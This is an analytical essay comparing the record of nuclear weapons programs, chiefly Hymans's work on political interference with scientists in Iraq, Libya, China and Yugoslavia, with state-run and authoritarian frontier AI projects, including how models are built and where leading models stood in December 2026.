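# What nuclear weapons programs can and cannot tell us about state-run and authoritarian AI projects

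## The question and the background it needs

Governments have tried to build nuclear weapons since the 1940s with very uneven results, and political scientists use that record to study how states manage difficult technical work. Later projects did worse than earlier ones, which is hard to explain because nuclear knowledge and equipment had spread much further by then. In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) counted seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven got a bomb, after about seven years on average. Of the ten countries that started after 1970, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years on average. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) name the ten in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Hymans's work. South Africa succeeded fairly quickly, and Pakistan and North Korea succeeded after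 long efforts. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria failed, and the outcome in Iran was still open.

Lack of money does not explain all of the failures. Iraq, an oil state, had spent $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium when the Gulf War interrupted the work. According to the Arms Control Association, Libya began a secret uranium-enrichment program in the early 1980s and from 1997 received centrifuges and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. (A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that a weapon needs.) When Libya gave up the project in December 2003, it had no operating enrichment plant, and inspectors found much of the imported equipment still in its packing crates.

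American intelligence agencies had a fairly accurate list of what Libya owned, but they misjudged what Libya could do with it. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a weapon by 2015 at the earliest, and in 2001 they moved that date to 2007. A US commission that later reviewed the episode concluded in *Case Study: Libya* (2005) that analysts had often equated purchases with capability, although a state that can buy the parts may be unable to put them together. Hymans explains the wider pattern by arguing that rulers in weakly governed states interfered with their scientists and so undermined their own programs. Gaurav Kampani, a reviewer in the 2013 roundtable, was not convinced that the evidence supports this.

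Governments are now making large purchases in AI. In June 2026 the European Commission published a plan to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology, and Canada followed a day later with its own AI plan, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). In the United States, Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) describes significant growth in federal AI contracts. A state would have to match the scale of private spending. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A government can order chips and data centers much as Libya ordered centrifuges, but its engineers may not be able to turn them into a leading model.

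### The question

Does political interference with technical staff predict slow or failed development of frontier AI? Frontier AI here means both the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them.

Interference means that a ruler or official overrides technical workers' professional autonomy, which is their control over their methods, standards and judgment of results. Paying for a project, choosing its goal or encouraging its staff does not count. Hymans draws a similar line in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), which argues that top leaders help a weapons project when they inspire and facilitate it, but harm it when they also try to command it in detail. A president supports an AI project by funding a data center and asking for the best model the country can build. A minister interferes by making engineers switch chip suppliers halfway through a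 training run, or by punishing the team that reports a disappointing test score.

"Slow or failed" is harder to apply to an AI program than to a nuclear weapons program, whose endpoint is the first working weapon. AI has no comparable endpoint because the frontier moves whenever a leading company releases a better model, so the natural measure is how many months a program trails the leaders. A program that trails by a year has failed to reach the frontier but may still give its government a model that works well for surveillance or tax collection.

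"Predict" is also a weaker claim than "cause". A state whose ruler meddles may also be short of engineers, universities and reliable suppliers, and those shortages could produce the failures that observers blame on the meddling. The difference hardly matters for forecasting what a given dictatorship will achieve, but it matters a good deal for advising a rich democracy, where leaders could meddle even without those shortages.

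### Legal-rational, neopatrimonial and personalist rule

The vocabulary goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In a legal-rational state, officials are bound by rules and chosen for competence. Someone who wants to build a house files plans, pays the posted fee and gets a permit if the plans meet the code. A neopatrimonial state has the same permit office and posted fee, but real power depends on personal loyalty to the ruler. The applicant gets the permit by knowing a friend of the governor, and a clerk who insists on the code may lose his job. "Personalist" describes an autocracy's leadership rather than its offices. In a personalist regime, one leader or a small circle rules without constraint from party, army or legislature. The president can stop the house because he dislikes the owner, and nobody can overrule him.

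Autocracies differ a great deal on this last point. A University of Chicago summary of a study by Christopher Blattman, Scott Gehlbach and Zeyang Yu gives examples from both ends of the range (UChicago Harris, 2025). In Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the leader ruled by decree, while in Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, the party and regular term limits constrained the president.

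Personalist and neopatrimonial rule often occur together, but one can exist without the other. Stalin's Soviet Union was about as close to one-man rule as a large state has come, but Hymans treats Soviet communism as a kind of bureaucratic state. He cites the historian David Holloway's finding that Soviet physicists kept their autonomy as a community while they built the bomb. We therefore can't infer how a country's engineers work just from knowing that it is a dictatorship, even a personalist one.

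### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Engineers call the adjustable strengths of these connections weights. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Nobody writes the model's skills by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes building such a system in several stages, which overlap in practice.

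Researchers first test changes to the design, the data or the training method on small models and try to work out which will still help at full size. Meanwhile, other staff collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and use existing models to generate "synthetic" examples. The large training run follows, using many thousands of chips together for weeks or months to produce a base model.

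Further training, or post-training, makes the base model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The developer then deploys the model on servers to answer users' requests. Deployment also takes computing power, especially for models that work through many intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from further training and from the extra computation used in answering. Earlier gains came mostly from using bigger models and more data in the initial large training run.

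A recent Chinese model shows how much a developer can gain by training an existing model further. The startup Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the successor as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Citing Moonshot's announcement, Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and that the successor differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

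Large training runs get most of the public attention but take a small share of the computing budget. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, though Epoch AI reports the same pattern at other laboratories.

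These proportions have two opposing implications for the question. Experiments depend on staff to judge what to try, when to stop, and whether a good-looking result is real. If political interference does harm, it probably does much of it in these decisions. But Epoch AI also points out that a competitor who learns from the leaders what works could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. A badly managed program might therefore stay fairly close behind by copying, even if it could never have led.

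Developing AI takes compute (the processing power used to train and run models), skilled people, algorithms, data and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of these resources are easier to buy than others. Chips are for sale, although export controls can shut a buyer out. A great deal of data is free to anyone who can collect and clean it. Some knowledge of algorithms is in published papers, and some is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and by working beside others, and documents do not fully convey it. People take tacit knowledge with them when they resign or emigrate, which they can do unless someone stops them.

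### Three kinds of state role

Talk of "state AI" tends to run together three arrangements that the nuclear record bears on to very different degrees.

The comparison with nuclear weapons programs applies most directly to a personalist government that runs its own AI program. In such a program, as in Saddam Hussein's bomb project, the ruler or his relatives pick the director, the staff work for the state, and a scientist who objects has few other potential employers in the country.

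A state-directed firm is a company whose main technical or investment choices are steered by a government, whoever owns it. Officials may tell it which chips to use or which products to build. It still has customers and rivals, and its managers usually lose money if the model is poor, so somebody inside the firm can see the damage bad orders do. Ownership is not a reliable sign of direction. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that US officials were considering public stakes in AI companies. A government could hold such a stake and leave every technical decision to the engineers, or a ministry could send weekly instructions to a company with no state shareholders. Large government contracts count as direction only if the government starts to dictate how the work is done.

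The remaining arrangement, a national AGI project, is so far only a proposal. A government would concentrate its country's frontier AI development under its own control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, though definitions vary. In a democracy, courts, legislators, elections and the press would constrain the project's leader, and its staff could quit. Politicians could still interfere. For instance, a cabinet member might impose a deadline, or a legislator might push for the data center to be built in his district. Even so, the failures of the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programs are weak evidence about such a project in a democracy. The American, British and French nuclear programs, which all succeeded, are closer precedents.

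### Where the leading models stood in December 2026

The most capable public models in December 2026 were American and closed, which means that the developer keeps the weights and sells access. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the distance between the two groups in days. He took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked back to the first day on which a public closed model had reached that score. These were the leaders on December 3:

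| Model | Developer | Weights | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | closed | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | open | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | open | 323 | 177 |

The best Chinese open-weight model was thus about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap differs somewhat on other measures. On its own index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55 for the Kimi model in October on a different Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the best models from OpenAI and Google on that list, each scored 53, as did Claude Fable 5.1.

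The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew to 93 only because 29 more days passed. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out, so Moonshot gained about a month on the leaders between the two releases, mainly through further training. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The comparison would miss those models, and it would also miss a secret government program.

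The three-month gap does not measure how much authoritarian rule slows AI development. Amazon's Ergo comes from a democracy and was nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. The gap between open and closed models also partly reflects which companies choose to release their weights. Moonshot is a startup, so its results are evidence about firms that operate under the Chinese government, and only indirect evidence about what a ministry's own laboratory could do. They do count against the crude claim that an autocracy cannot produce a model near the frontier. They don't refute the narrower claim about interference, because Moonshot's engineers may have faced little of it, or may have made up for it by learning from the leading developers' work.

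### What each kind of evidence can show

Nuclear case histories give the closest view of how meddling damages a project, including who gave which order and what broke afterwards. But they cover few projects, most of them secret, so they are a poor guide to how often meddling makes a project fail. They also apply to AI only to the extent that the two technologies need the same kind of organization, and judging that requires comparing the technologies. Cross-national statistics cover many more cases but show less about how the damage happens. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu used data on 179 countries from 1960 to 2010, enough to separate personalist regimes from other autocracies, but they measured economic growth, which is very different from the quality of a language model.

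Earlier state technology projects resemble state-run AI projects more closely. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project (1982–1993) was a government AI effort in a democracy, so it helps separate the effects of state direction from those of dictatorship. Fraud in China's state-backed chip projects bears on whether officials can tell real progress from false. China's crackdown on its technology firms allows a before-and-after comparison, though other things changed in the same years. Exit bans and similar restrictions on researchers bear on the supply of skilled people and on whether a ruler who mistreats them suffers consequences.

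Utilization figures, which measure the share of installed computing power that does useful work, are the closest to a direct check on the Libyan error because they can show whether the machines a state has bought are running. Russia and the Gulf monarchies are the current cases. Both combine concentrated power with ambitions in AI, but they differ widely in money and in access to foreign partners. Two cases with a few years of history can illustrate an argument but are not enough to settle it. Proposals for national AGI projects contain no results, but they are useful for their details about who would decide what, which determines how much room officials would have to interfere.

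## What case histories of nuclear weapons programs show about political control

Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* tries to explain why later nuclear weapons projects did so much worse than earlier ones. Hymans took most of his cases from a list by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. He dated the start of each project to the year the country's leaders decided to pursue a bomb, which leaves out countries that only explored the option. He dated the end to the first successful test, the deployment of an untested weapon, or the leaders' decision to give up.

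| Country | Start | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | bomb |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | bomb |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | bomb |
| France | 1954 | 6 | bomb |
| China | 1955 | 9 | bomb |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | bomb |
| India | 1964 | 10 | bomb |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | bomb |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | bomb |
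| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | bomb |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 so far | open |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | abandoned |

The seventeen-year average for projects begun after 1970 comes from only three successes, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. Foreign attacks also ended some of the failed projects early. Iraq's project was nine years old when the Gulf War stopped it, and Syria's was about six when Israel bombed its reactor site. Israel needed fifteen years and Pakistan eighteen, so the Iraqi and Syrian projects might have succeeded with more time. Hymans calls all such lists quite unreliable because governments keep this work secret, though he found the same trend in the other lists he checked.

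Hymans also argues against more familiar explanations for the slowdown. Experience should have helped the later projects, because most of those countries had run a research reactor for years before they sought a bomb, while American, Soviet and British scientists started with an almost unknown technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1970, but Hymans notes that its inspections and export controls became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began. In his 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he points out that the countries that built a bomb were poorer on average when they started than the countries that failed, so poverty doesn't explain the pattern either. A project also doesn't need constant enthusiasm from political leaders. France tested a bomb in 1960 even though several prime ministers had tried to bury their predecessor's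 1954 decision to build one.

### From weak institutions to slow work

Hymans's own explanation starts with the type of state. In a legal-rational state, a leader who overrules engineers on a technical matter breaks accepted norms and faces consequences. In a neopatrimonial state, very little stops him, and Hymans says the bureaucracy practically expects him to interfere. Rulers in such states tend to run a weapons project by appealing to the scientists' greed and fear.

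The scientists then lose their professional autonomy. Orders or ideology settle questions that experts should settle by argument and measurement, and people who no longer control their work stop caring much about it. Officials learn to avoid attention. The ruler wanted speed but gets sloth, corruption and constant blame-shifting. He also loses the honest reports he needs to notice the problem, because nobody wants to bring bad news.

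Hymans's theory has the counterintuitive implication that in a neopatrimonial state, a ruler who badly wants the bomb is likely to intrude more and so slow the work down. This helps distinguish his explanation from the simpler one that the country lacked good engineers, because a lack of engineers alone would not make a project do worse when its ruler cared more about it.

In the 2013 roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Hymans defined good management as giving scientists ample resources, letting them control their own work process, and winning their emotional commitment, most likely by appealing to national pride. Of these, oil money buys only the resources. National pride can partly make up for poor organization, so Hymans advises against bombing nuclear sites or assassinating scientists. Such attacks can unite a demoralized staff behind a ruler they dislike.

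### Iraq before and after Hussein Kamel

Hymans's most direct example of the damage is Iraq. In the years before 1981, Saddam Hussein dismissed and jailed officials and scientists in the nuclear program. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's top nuclear scientist, was under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. After Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor in June 1981, Saddam released Jafar, put him back in charge and committed the country to building a weapon. According to Hymans, the project progressed well for a while because the attack had stirred the scientists' national pride.

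Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, took control of Iraq's nuclear program in 1987. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book, writes that Kamel took over in May and abruptly replaced the program's existing method of enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. Kamel also set scientists against one another and made them repeat work others had finished. He bought sensitive materials on the black market so openly that foreign watchdogs began to notice.

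Fear damaged the reporting as well as the work. In 1987 Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid of displeasing Kamel. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the costly rotor cracked on its first test run. Kamel's deadline was absurd, but even a reasonable manager would have been planning from a false estimate.

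Kampani read the same history differently in the 2013 roundtable, noting that Saddam left his scientists alone between 1981 and 1987 and that they achieved little. He put much of the blame on Jafar, who insisted on his own technical approach over a proven one and restricted contact between colleagues. Iraq also had too few skilled workers and a weak industrial base. The same regime succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, which is hard to explain if personal rule ruins complex technical work in general. Hymans answered that Saddam had been a threat to his scientists throughout, and that Kamel's arrival made the political control suffocating. He welcomed comparing different technologies within one country, but he did not explain why the missile program succeeded.

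Later archival work gives Kampani some support. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, found that scientists usually ran the Iraqi and Libyan programs without interference from the ruler. Saddam didn't know what was going on. In 1985 his leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency. This was a serious mistake because Kamel ran that agency, and Saddam responded by giving him the nuclear program.

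In this account, Kamel was brutal but not wholly destructive. He threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never carried out the threat. He ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment in Germany and elsewhere, and the program began to make some progress. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans finds that scenario implausible because Saddam's political needs and personality drove the invasion, which makes it hard to imagine him not invading. During the war, the regime made its top nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields, which suggests to Hymans that Saddam had already given up on them.

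Saddam brought Kamel in after the project had fallen behind, so Kamel can't have caused the original delay. This weakens the comparison between the years before and after his arrival. Interference explains the cracked rotor well but the six slow years before it poorly. The two accounts do agree that frightened subordinates hid the true state of the work from their superiors.

In Libya the state was too weak to make much of an effort, and giving scientists more autonomy would not have been enough to fix that. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions during the 1970s, and the country could not educate enough scientists and engineers. According to Braut-Hegghammer, scientists often did not turn up for work, and the regime couldn't fire them because it had so few. Some imported equipment stayed in its packaging because the staff feared that the unstable electricity supply would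 break it.

### China's bomb and the argument about regimes

China is the hardest case for the theory because Mao Zedong's rule was highly personal and the project succeeded anyway. China tested its first bomb in 1964, nine years after the project began and three years before the original target date. Hymans follows the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai in crediting General Nie Rongzhen, who led the project and chose people for their expertise rather than their political reliability. Nie liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant," by which he meant that he served the experts.

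Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and the authorities then sent leading nuclear scientists and engineers to work on pig farms. If Nie had only kept to the original schedule instead of beating it, the bomb would have been due in the middle of this upheaval. China's nuclear submarine project was still under way when the purges began, and it suffered badly. The comparison between the two projects is among the best evidence Hymans has, because the country and the ruler were the same but the degree of political interference in the work differed. The comparison is imperfect, since a submarine and its missiles pose different engineering problems from a bomb. Kampani adds that China's submarine-launched missiles took nearly two decades to mature even after Mao, when institutions were stronger and foreign technology was easier to get.

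Hymans claims that respect for scientists makes a project efficient and that a state's institutions determine whether its leaders show that respect. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who also took part in the 2013 roundtable, used China to separate the two claims. He finds the first persuasive and thinks the Soviet and Chinese successes fit it. But he counts both states as neopatrimonial, so their success is evidence against the second. Kampani goes further and sees more political interference in Mao's bomb project than in Saddam's.

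Hymans replied that "institutions are not destiny." They create strong tendencies, which exceptional people or circumstances can cancel out or make worse. Nie helped counteract them in China, while Kamel made them worse in Iraq. Hymans also objected to sorting states into two categories, and places them on a spectrum from neopatrimonial to legal-rational, along which a state can move. In China, he argues, one faction around Mao was pulling the state toward personal rule while another around President Liu Shaoqi was building up rules and offices. The nuclear program made exceptional progress when Liu's faction was stronger and ran into trouble when Mao's was. Kampani concluded that neopatrimonial rule was necessary but not sufficient for failure, and Hymans accepted this as a fair summary of what he had tried to prove.

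These replies make the theory more believable but less useful for forecasting. If one gifted general can shield a project from Mao, an outsider who knows only the type of regime knows little about the project. A forecaster needs to know who stands between the ruler and the engineers, and whether that person is likely to keep the job. Foreign observers can seldom find this out while a secret program is running.

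### Yugoslavia's departing scientists

In Yugoslavia, bad management and scientists' chance to leave reinforced each other. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) analyzes the case using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between three responses to a disappointing organization, which are putting up with it (loyalty), complaining (voice) and leaving (exit). A scientist with friends and job offers abroad can leave more easily. He can also complain more safely at home, because he has somewhere to go and because punishing him would attract attention.

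Yugoslavia's nuclear program started well under President Josip Broz Tito. It had a small group of able physicists and three nuclear institutes. Both sides in the Cold War courted Yugoslavia with research reactors, equipment and training under "Atoms for Peace," the common name for programs that shared civilian nuclear technology. The head of Norway's nuclear program visited in 1952 and got the impression that only a shortage of money held the Yugoslavs back. The money soon arrived, but scientists began to leave. Seven men had led one of the institutes during the program's first decade. By 1961, six of them had resigned and four had left the country. The seventh resigned and emigrated in 1964.

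Some of them left after losing political fights. Anton Peterlin, the founding director of the institute in Ljubljana, lost one in 1958 and moved to Germany, then to the United States. His successor, a strict disciplinarian with no scientific background, tried to keep the physicist Bogdan Povh in the country by barring him even from foreign conferences. Povh, who had never thought of emigrating before, slipped out on a tourist visa in 1962 and later directed a leading physics institute in Heidelberg.

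Ivan Supek, the founding director of the institute in Zagreb, chose to stay and speak out against the government's nuclear plans. He built up an international reputation so that the secret police chief who oversaw the program would find it difficult to get rid of him. Supek lost his directorship in 1958 but stayed on the program's scientific council and kept campaigning there until 1962.

Departures rose sharply after the government halved the program's funding in 1966. By 1968 a fifth of the scientific staff at Vinča, the largest institute, were working abroad. Between 1968 and 1973, 1,384 scientists of all kinds left Yugoslavia. Industry also lost specialists, and by 1970, 34 percent of the country's most highly qualified metallurgists were working in other countries.

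At a meeting in 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, Tito nevertheless ordered his military and scientific leaders to build a bomb. Ivo Slaus, a physicist who was there, thought the order was megalomania or, more likely, a diplomatic bluff. He went along with it in public and left for a research stay in Washington less than a month later. The weapons program never reached an advanced state, according to *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* (Potter, Miljanic and Slaus, 2000), which Slaus co-wrote.

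The departures were a secondary cause of the failure. Hymans mainly blames poor organization and argues that the loss of scientists sped up the collapse and made recovery nearly impossible. Kampani wonders whether the scientists left to protect their professional values or for better pay and conditions. The difference matters for policy, because a government can raise salaries more easily than it can change how it treats experts. Hymans limits his argument to smaller countries, since China and India have enough scientists to lose many of them and still benefit from their contacts abroad.

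### When foreign help fails to help

Hymans draws on research into technology transfer to argue that recipients of nuclear cooperation often gain much less than suppliers provide, contrary to what most analysts had assumed. The supplier may be unable or unwilling to pass on tacit knowledge, and a disorganized recipient may learn to run what it has bought without learning to build anything further. He argues that Yugoslavia even lost expertise through such cooperation, because the fellowships meant to train its scientists introduced them to foreign employers who later hired them.

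Fuhrmann had argued in his own book that civilian nuclear assistance encourages the spread of weapons, and he doubted that Yugoslavia was typical. India clearly benefited from such help. He thought that Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would probably have done better, or gone faster, if more of their people had trained abroad. He said Hymans would have to show that, in most neopatrimonial states, either assistance drove scientists away or projects with less assistance ran more efficiently.

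Hymans replied in the same roundtable that Fuhrmann was attacking a stronger claim than the one in his book, which is that badly managed projects benefit far less from foreign help than well-managed ones, and that some may end up worse off. He cited statistical tests covering more countries by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, published in 2013 as "Stop Helping Me," which support Hymans over Fuhrmann. An earlier statistical study by Philipp Bleek had also found, in some of its models, that countries with more civilian nuclear assistance were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe the assistance was the reason and suspected some factor he had not measured.

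That suspicion is reasonable. Countries that need a lot of help may also be the least able to build anything, which would produce the correlation even if the help did no harm. The milder claim, that help is worth less to a badly run project, has better support. It fits both the Libyan purchases and the Yugoslav fellowships, and it doesn't depend on help being harmful.

### Perón and the physicist nobody checked

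Argentina is not in the table because Hymans found that it never had a dedicated weapons project. He includes it as a case of a ruler who recruited foreign talent and chose badly. After the Second World War, Argentina hired scientists and engineers from defeated Germany. President Juan Perón picked one of them, an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter, to run a secret program to achieve controlled fusion, which produces energy by joining atomic nuclei. Richter built a large laboratory on a remote island in the Andes. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had succeeded.

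Richter had misinterpreted his own experiment. Hymans calls him a mixture of con man and madman, with no peer-reviewed publications. Perón realized his mistake only after the announcement drew ridicule around the world. By then he had lost the support of Argentina's scientists, including Enrique Gaviola, the head of the national physics association, who said he would now serve the president only as a member of Richter's firing squad.

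Kampani instead concludes from cases like this one that a ruler has to appraise his experts as well as motivate them, but usually knows too little to judge them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the person giving the orders depends on someone who knows far more about the work. Established scientific institutions reduce the problem by letting other experts examine the results, but a secret program shuts those experts out. Hymans similarly observes that a would-be nuclear state receives applications from cranks, swindlers and spies as well as from real weapons scientists, and that a badly run state often can't tell them apart.

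The Argentine case fits Kampani's emphasis better than it fits Hymans's account of good management. Perón gave Richter money and autonomy and treated the work as a source of national pride. By Hymans's three conditions, he managed this one physicist fairly well. Autonomy helps only if the people who receive it are competent, and someone has to be able to check whether they are.

### The crude index and its correction

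Hymans also made a rough statistical check, because a few case studies can't show how common a pattern is. He compared the outcomes of the weapons projects with an index of government capacity, which he used as a proxy for the difference between neopatrimonial and legal-rational states. In his reply to the reviewers, he warns that this measure is "really very crude" and that he puts little weight on it.

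In footnote 10 of the reply, Hymans also corrects an error in the published result. The book reports a correlation of 0.77 between government capacity and project efficiency, but the correct figure is −0.57. The minus sign presumably means that states with more capacity needed fewer years. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so the correction lowers that share from about 59 percent to about 32 percent. Hymans adds that the relationship remains strongly statistically significant.

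Fuhrmann's review lists ten countries that scored 0.5 or less on an index running from −1 to 2. Four of them built a bomb (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea), five gave up, and Iran's outcome was still open. Of the seven countries not on the list, six succeeded and only South Korea gave up. Hymans would expect this kind of difference, although with so few countries, changing one or two labels would alter it noticeably.

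The labels are open to dispute. Fuhrmann calls the Soviet Union neopatrimonial, but it is not among his ten low scorers. India is among them, with about the same score as Yugoslavia, yet Hymans treats India as a rare developing country with strong legal-rational institutions, inherited from British rule. He may well be right, but he made that judgment knowing that India's project had succeeded, and knowing the result makes it easy to find good institutions behind a success. Hymans asks for more direct and less subjective measures of how states work.

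Fuhrmann also objects that the case studies do not test rival causes seriously enough. He argues that the American project was fast partly because the country was fighting a world war, and that Brazil may have given up because its region had become safer. Hymans replied that he had studied only dedicated projects in order to hold leaders' commitment roughly constant. He added that strong commitment has mixed effects, citing Mao, whose interest in the bomb both helped and hindered the people building it. He agreed that researchers should now measure management against other causes, but thought there was too little research to do this when he wrote the book. It remains unclear how much of the slowdown comes from management and how much from weak industry, foreign pressure or a changed need for the weapon.

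### Four hypotheses for AI

If Hymans is right about autonomy, AI teams that control their own methods and schedules should progress faster than teams with similar money, compute and skills whose political superiors dictate technical choices. A fair test has to match those resources, because otherwise a shortage of engineers could look like the effect of political interference. China's bomb and submarine projects support this hypothesis, and so does the 45-day deadline in Iraq. Iraq's slow progress in the years before Kamel suggests that autonomy alone is not enough. A tightly controlled AI laboratory that kept up with the leaders without copying them would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

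Richter's fusion claim and the silence of those around Saddam suggest that rulers without independent vetting will be deceived. In AI, officials would announce or fund breakthroughs that outside testing later fails to confirm. This should happen more often where nobody outside the project is allowed to check the results than where rival experts can publish unwelcome findings and keep their jobs. The case histories support this prediction more consistently than the one about autonomy, since Hymans, Kampani and Braut-Hegghammer all describe rulers who did not know what their scientists were achieving.

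The Yugoslav case suggests that talented researchers leave when politicians mistreat them and another country offers good work. If so, after a government tightens its control over AI researchers, more of the best ones should move abroad, and the projects they leave should then fall behind. The departures must come before the decline to support this prediction, because researchers also leave projects that are already failing. The effect should be weaker in a country as large as China, which can replace many of the people it loses. A government that closes its borders may keep its researchers without getting their best work.

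The most disputed hypothesis is that foreign help benefits only well-managed projects. For AI, such help includes imported chips, training abroad and partnerships with foreign companies. Two countries that buy the same equipment should get very different results if one lets competent engineers run the project and the other doesn't. Hymans makes a weaker claim, that badly run projects gain far less from foreign help, not that they gain nothing. A poorly managed program that got close to the frontier by buying foreign technology would count against even this weaker claim.

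## Whether frontier AI needs the organization that nuclear weapons needed

Political interference can ruin a project only if it damages something the project depends on. Nuclear weapons programs depended on the judgment of a few specialists, on plants that took years to build, and on honest reports of failure. If frontier AI depends on the same things, the nuclear record is a useful guide. But a badly run AI project may be able to buy or copy what it can't produce itself, in which case relying on the nuclear record would lead us to overestimate how often such projects fail.

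The table lists the main differences. The "nuclear lesson" is Hymans's claim that projects do badly when politicians override their scientists.

| Feature | Bomb programs | Frontier AI | Effect on the nuclear lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | fissile material, which states usually had to make | advanced chips, which many states can buy | weaker while chips are for sale |
| Plant | built for one purpose | reusable and often rentable | weaker |
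| Scientists | often isolated, sometimes captive | mobile and highly paid | stronger where they can leave |
| Knowledge | mostly secret | partly published, and rivals can copy results | weaker for followers |
| Tests | few at full scale | constant small experiments | weaker if honest results reach the top |
| Goal | a working weapon | a frontier that keeps moving | stronger for leading, weaker for useful AI |

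### Skill that blueprints leave out

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could forget how to build nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they give riding a bicycle as an example of tacit knowledge. Most people can do it, but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

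The full study, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, starts with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Some physicists thought the design would be easy once they had enough uranium or plutonium. The first plans, from 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of the basic physics was established by early 1943, but the engineering was much harder than expected. For instance, the staff had to learn to cast high explosives without cracks or bubbles and to set them off at every point almost simultaneously.

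MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who by then simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers still relied on a feel for which parts of a simulation to trust. They said a new colleague with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers. One of them had tried to write a classified textbook but gave up. Some of this testimony came from people arguing against a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress experience. But MacKenzie notes that the minority in the laboratories who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

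Attempts to copy a bomb give more direct evidence. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists needed four years to build their copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, even though it had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos. None of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium, and the team filled gaps in the explosive charges with adhesive tape. According to US officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, but Pakistan reportedly still needed several years to master the technique.

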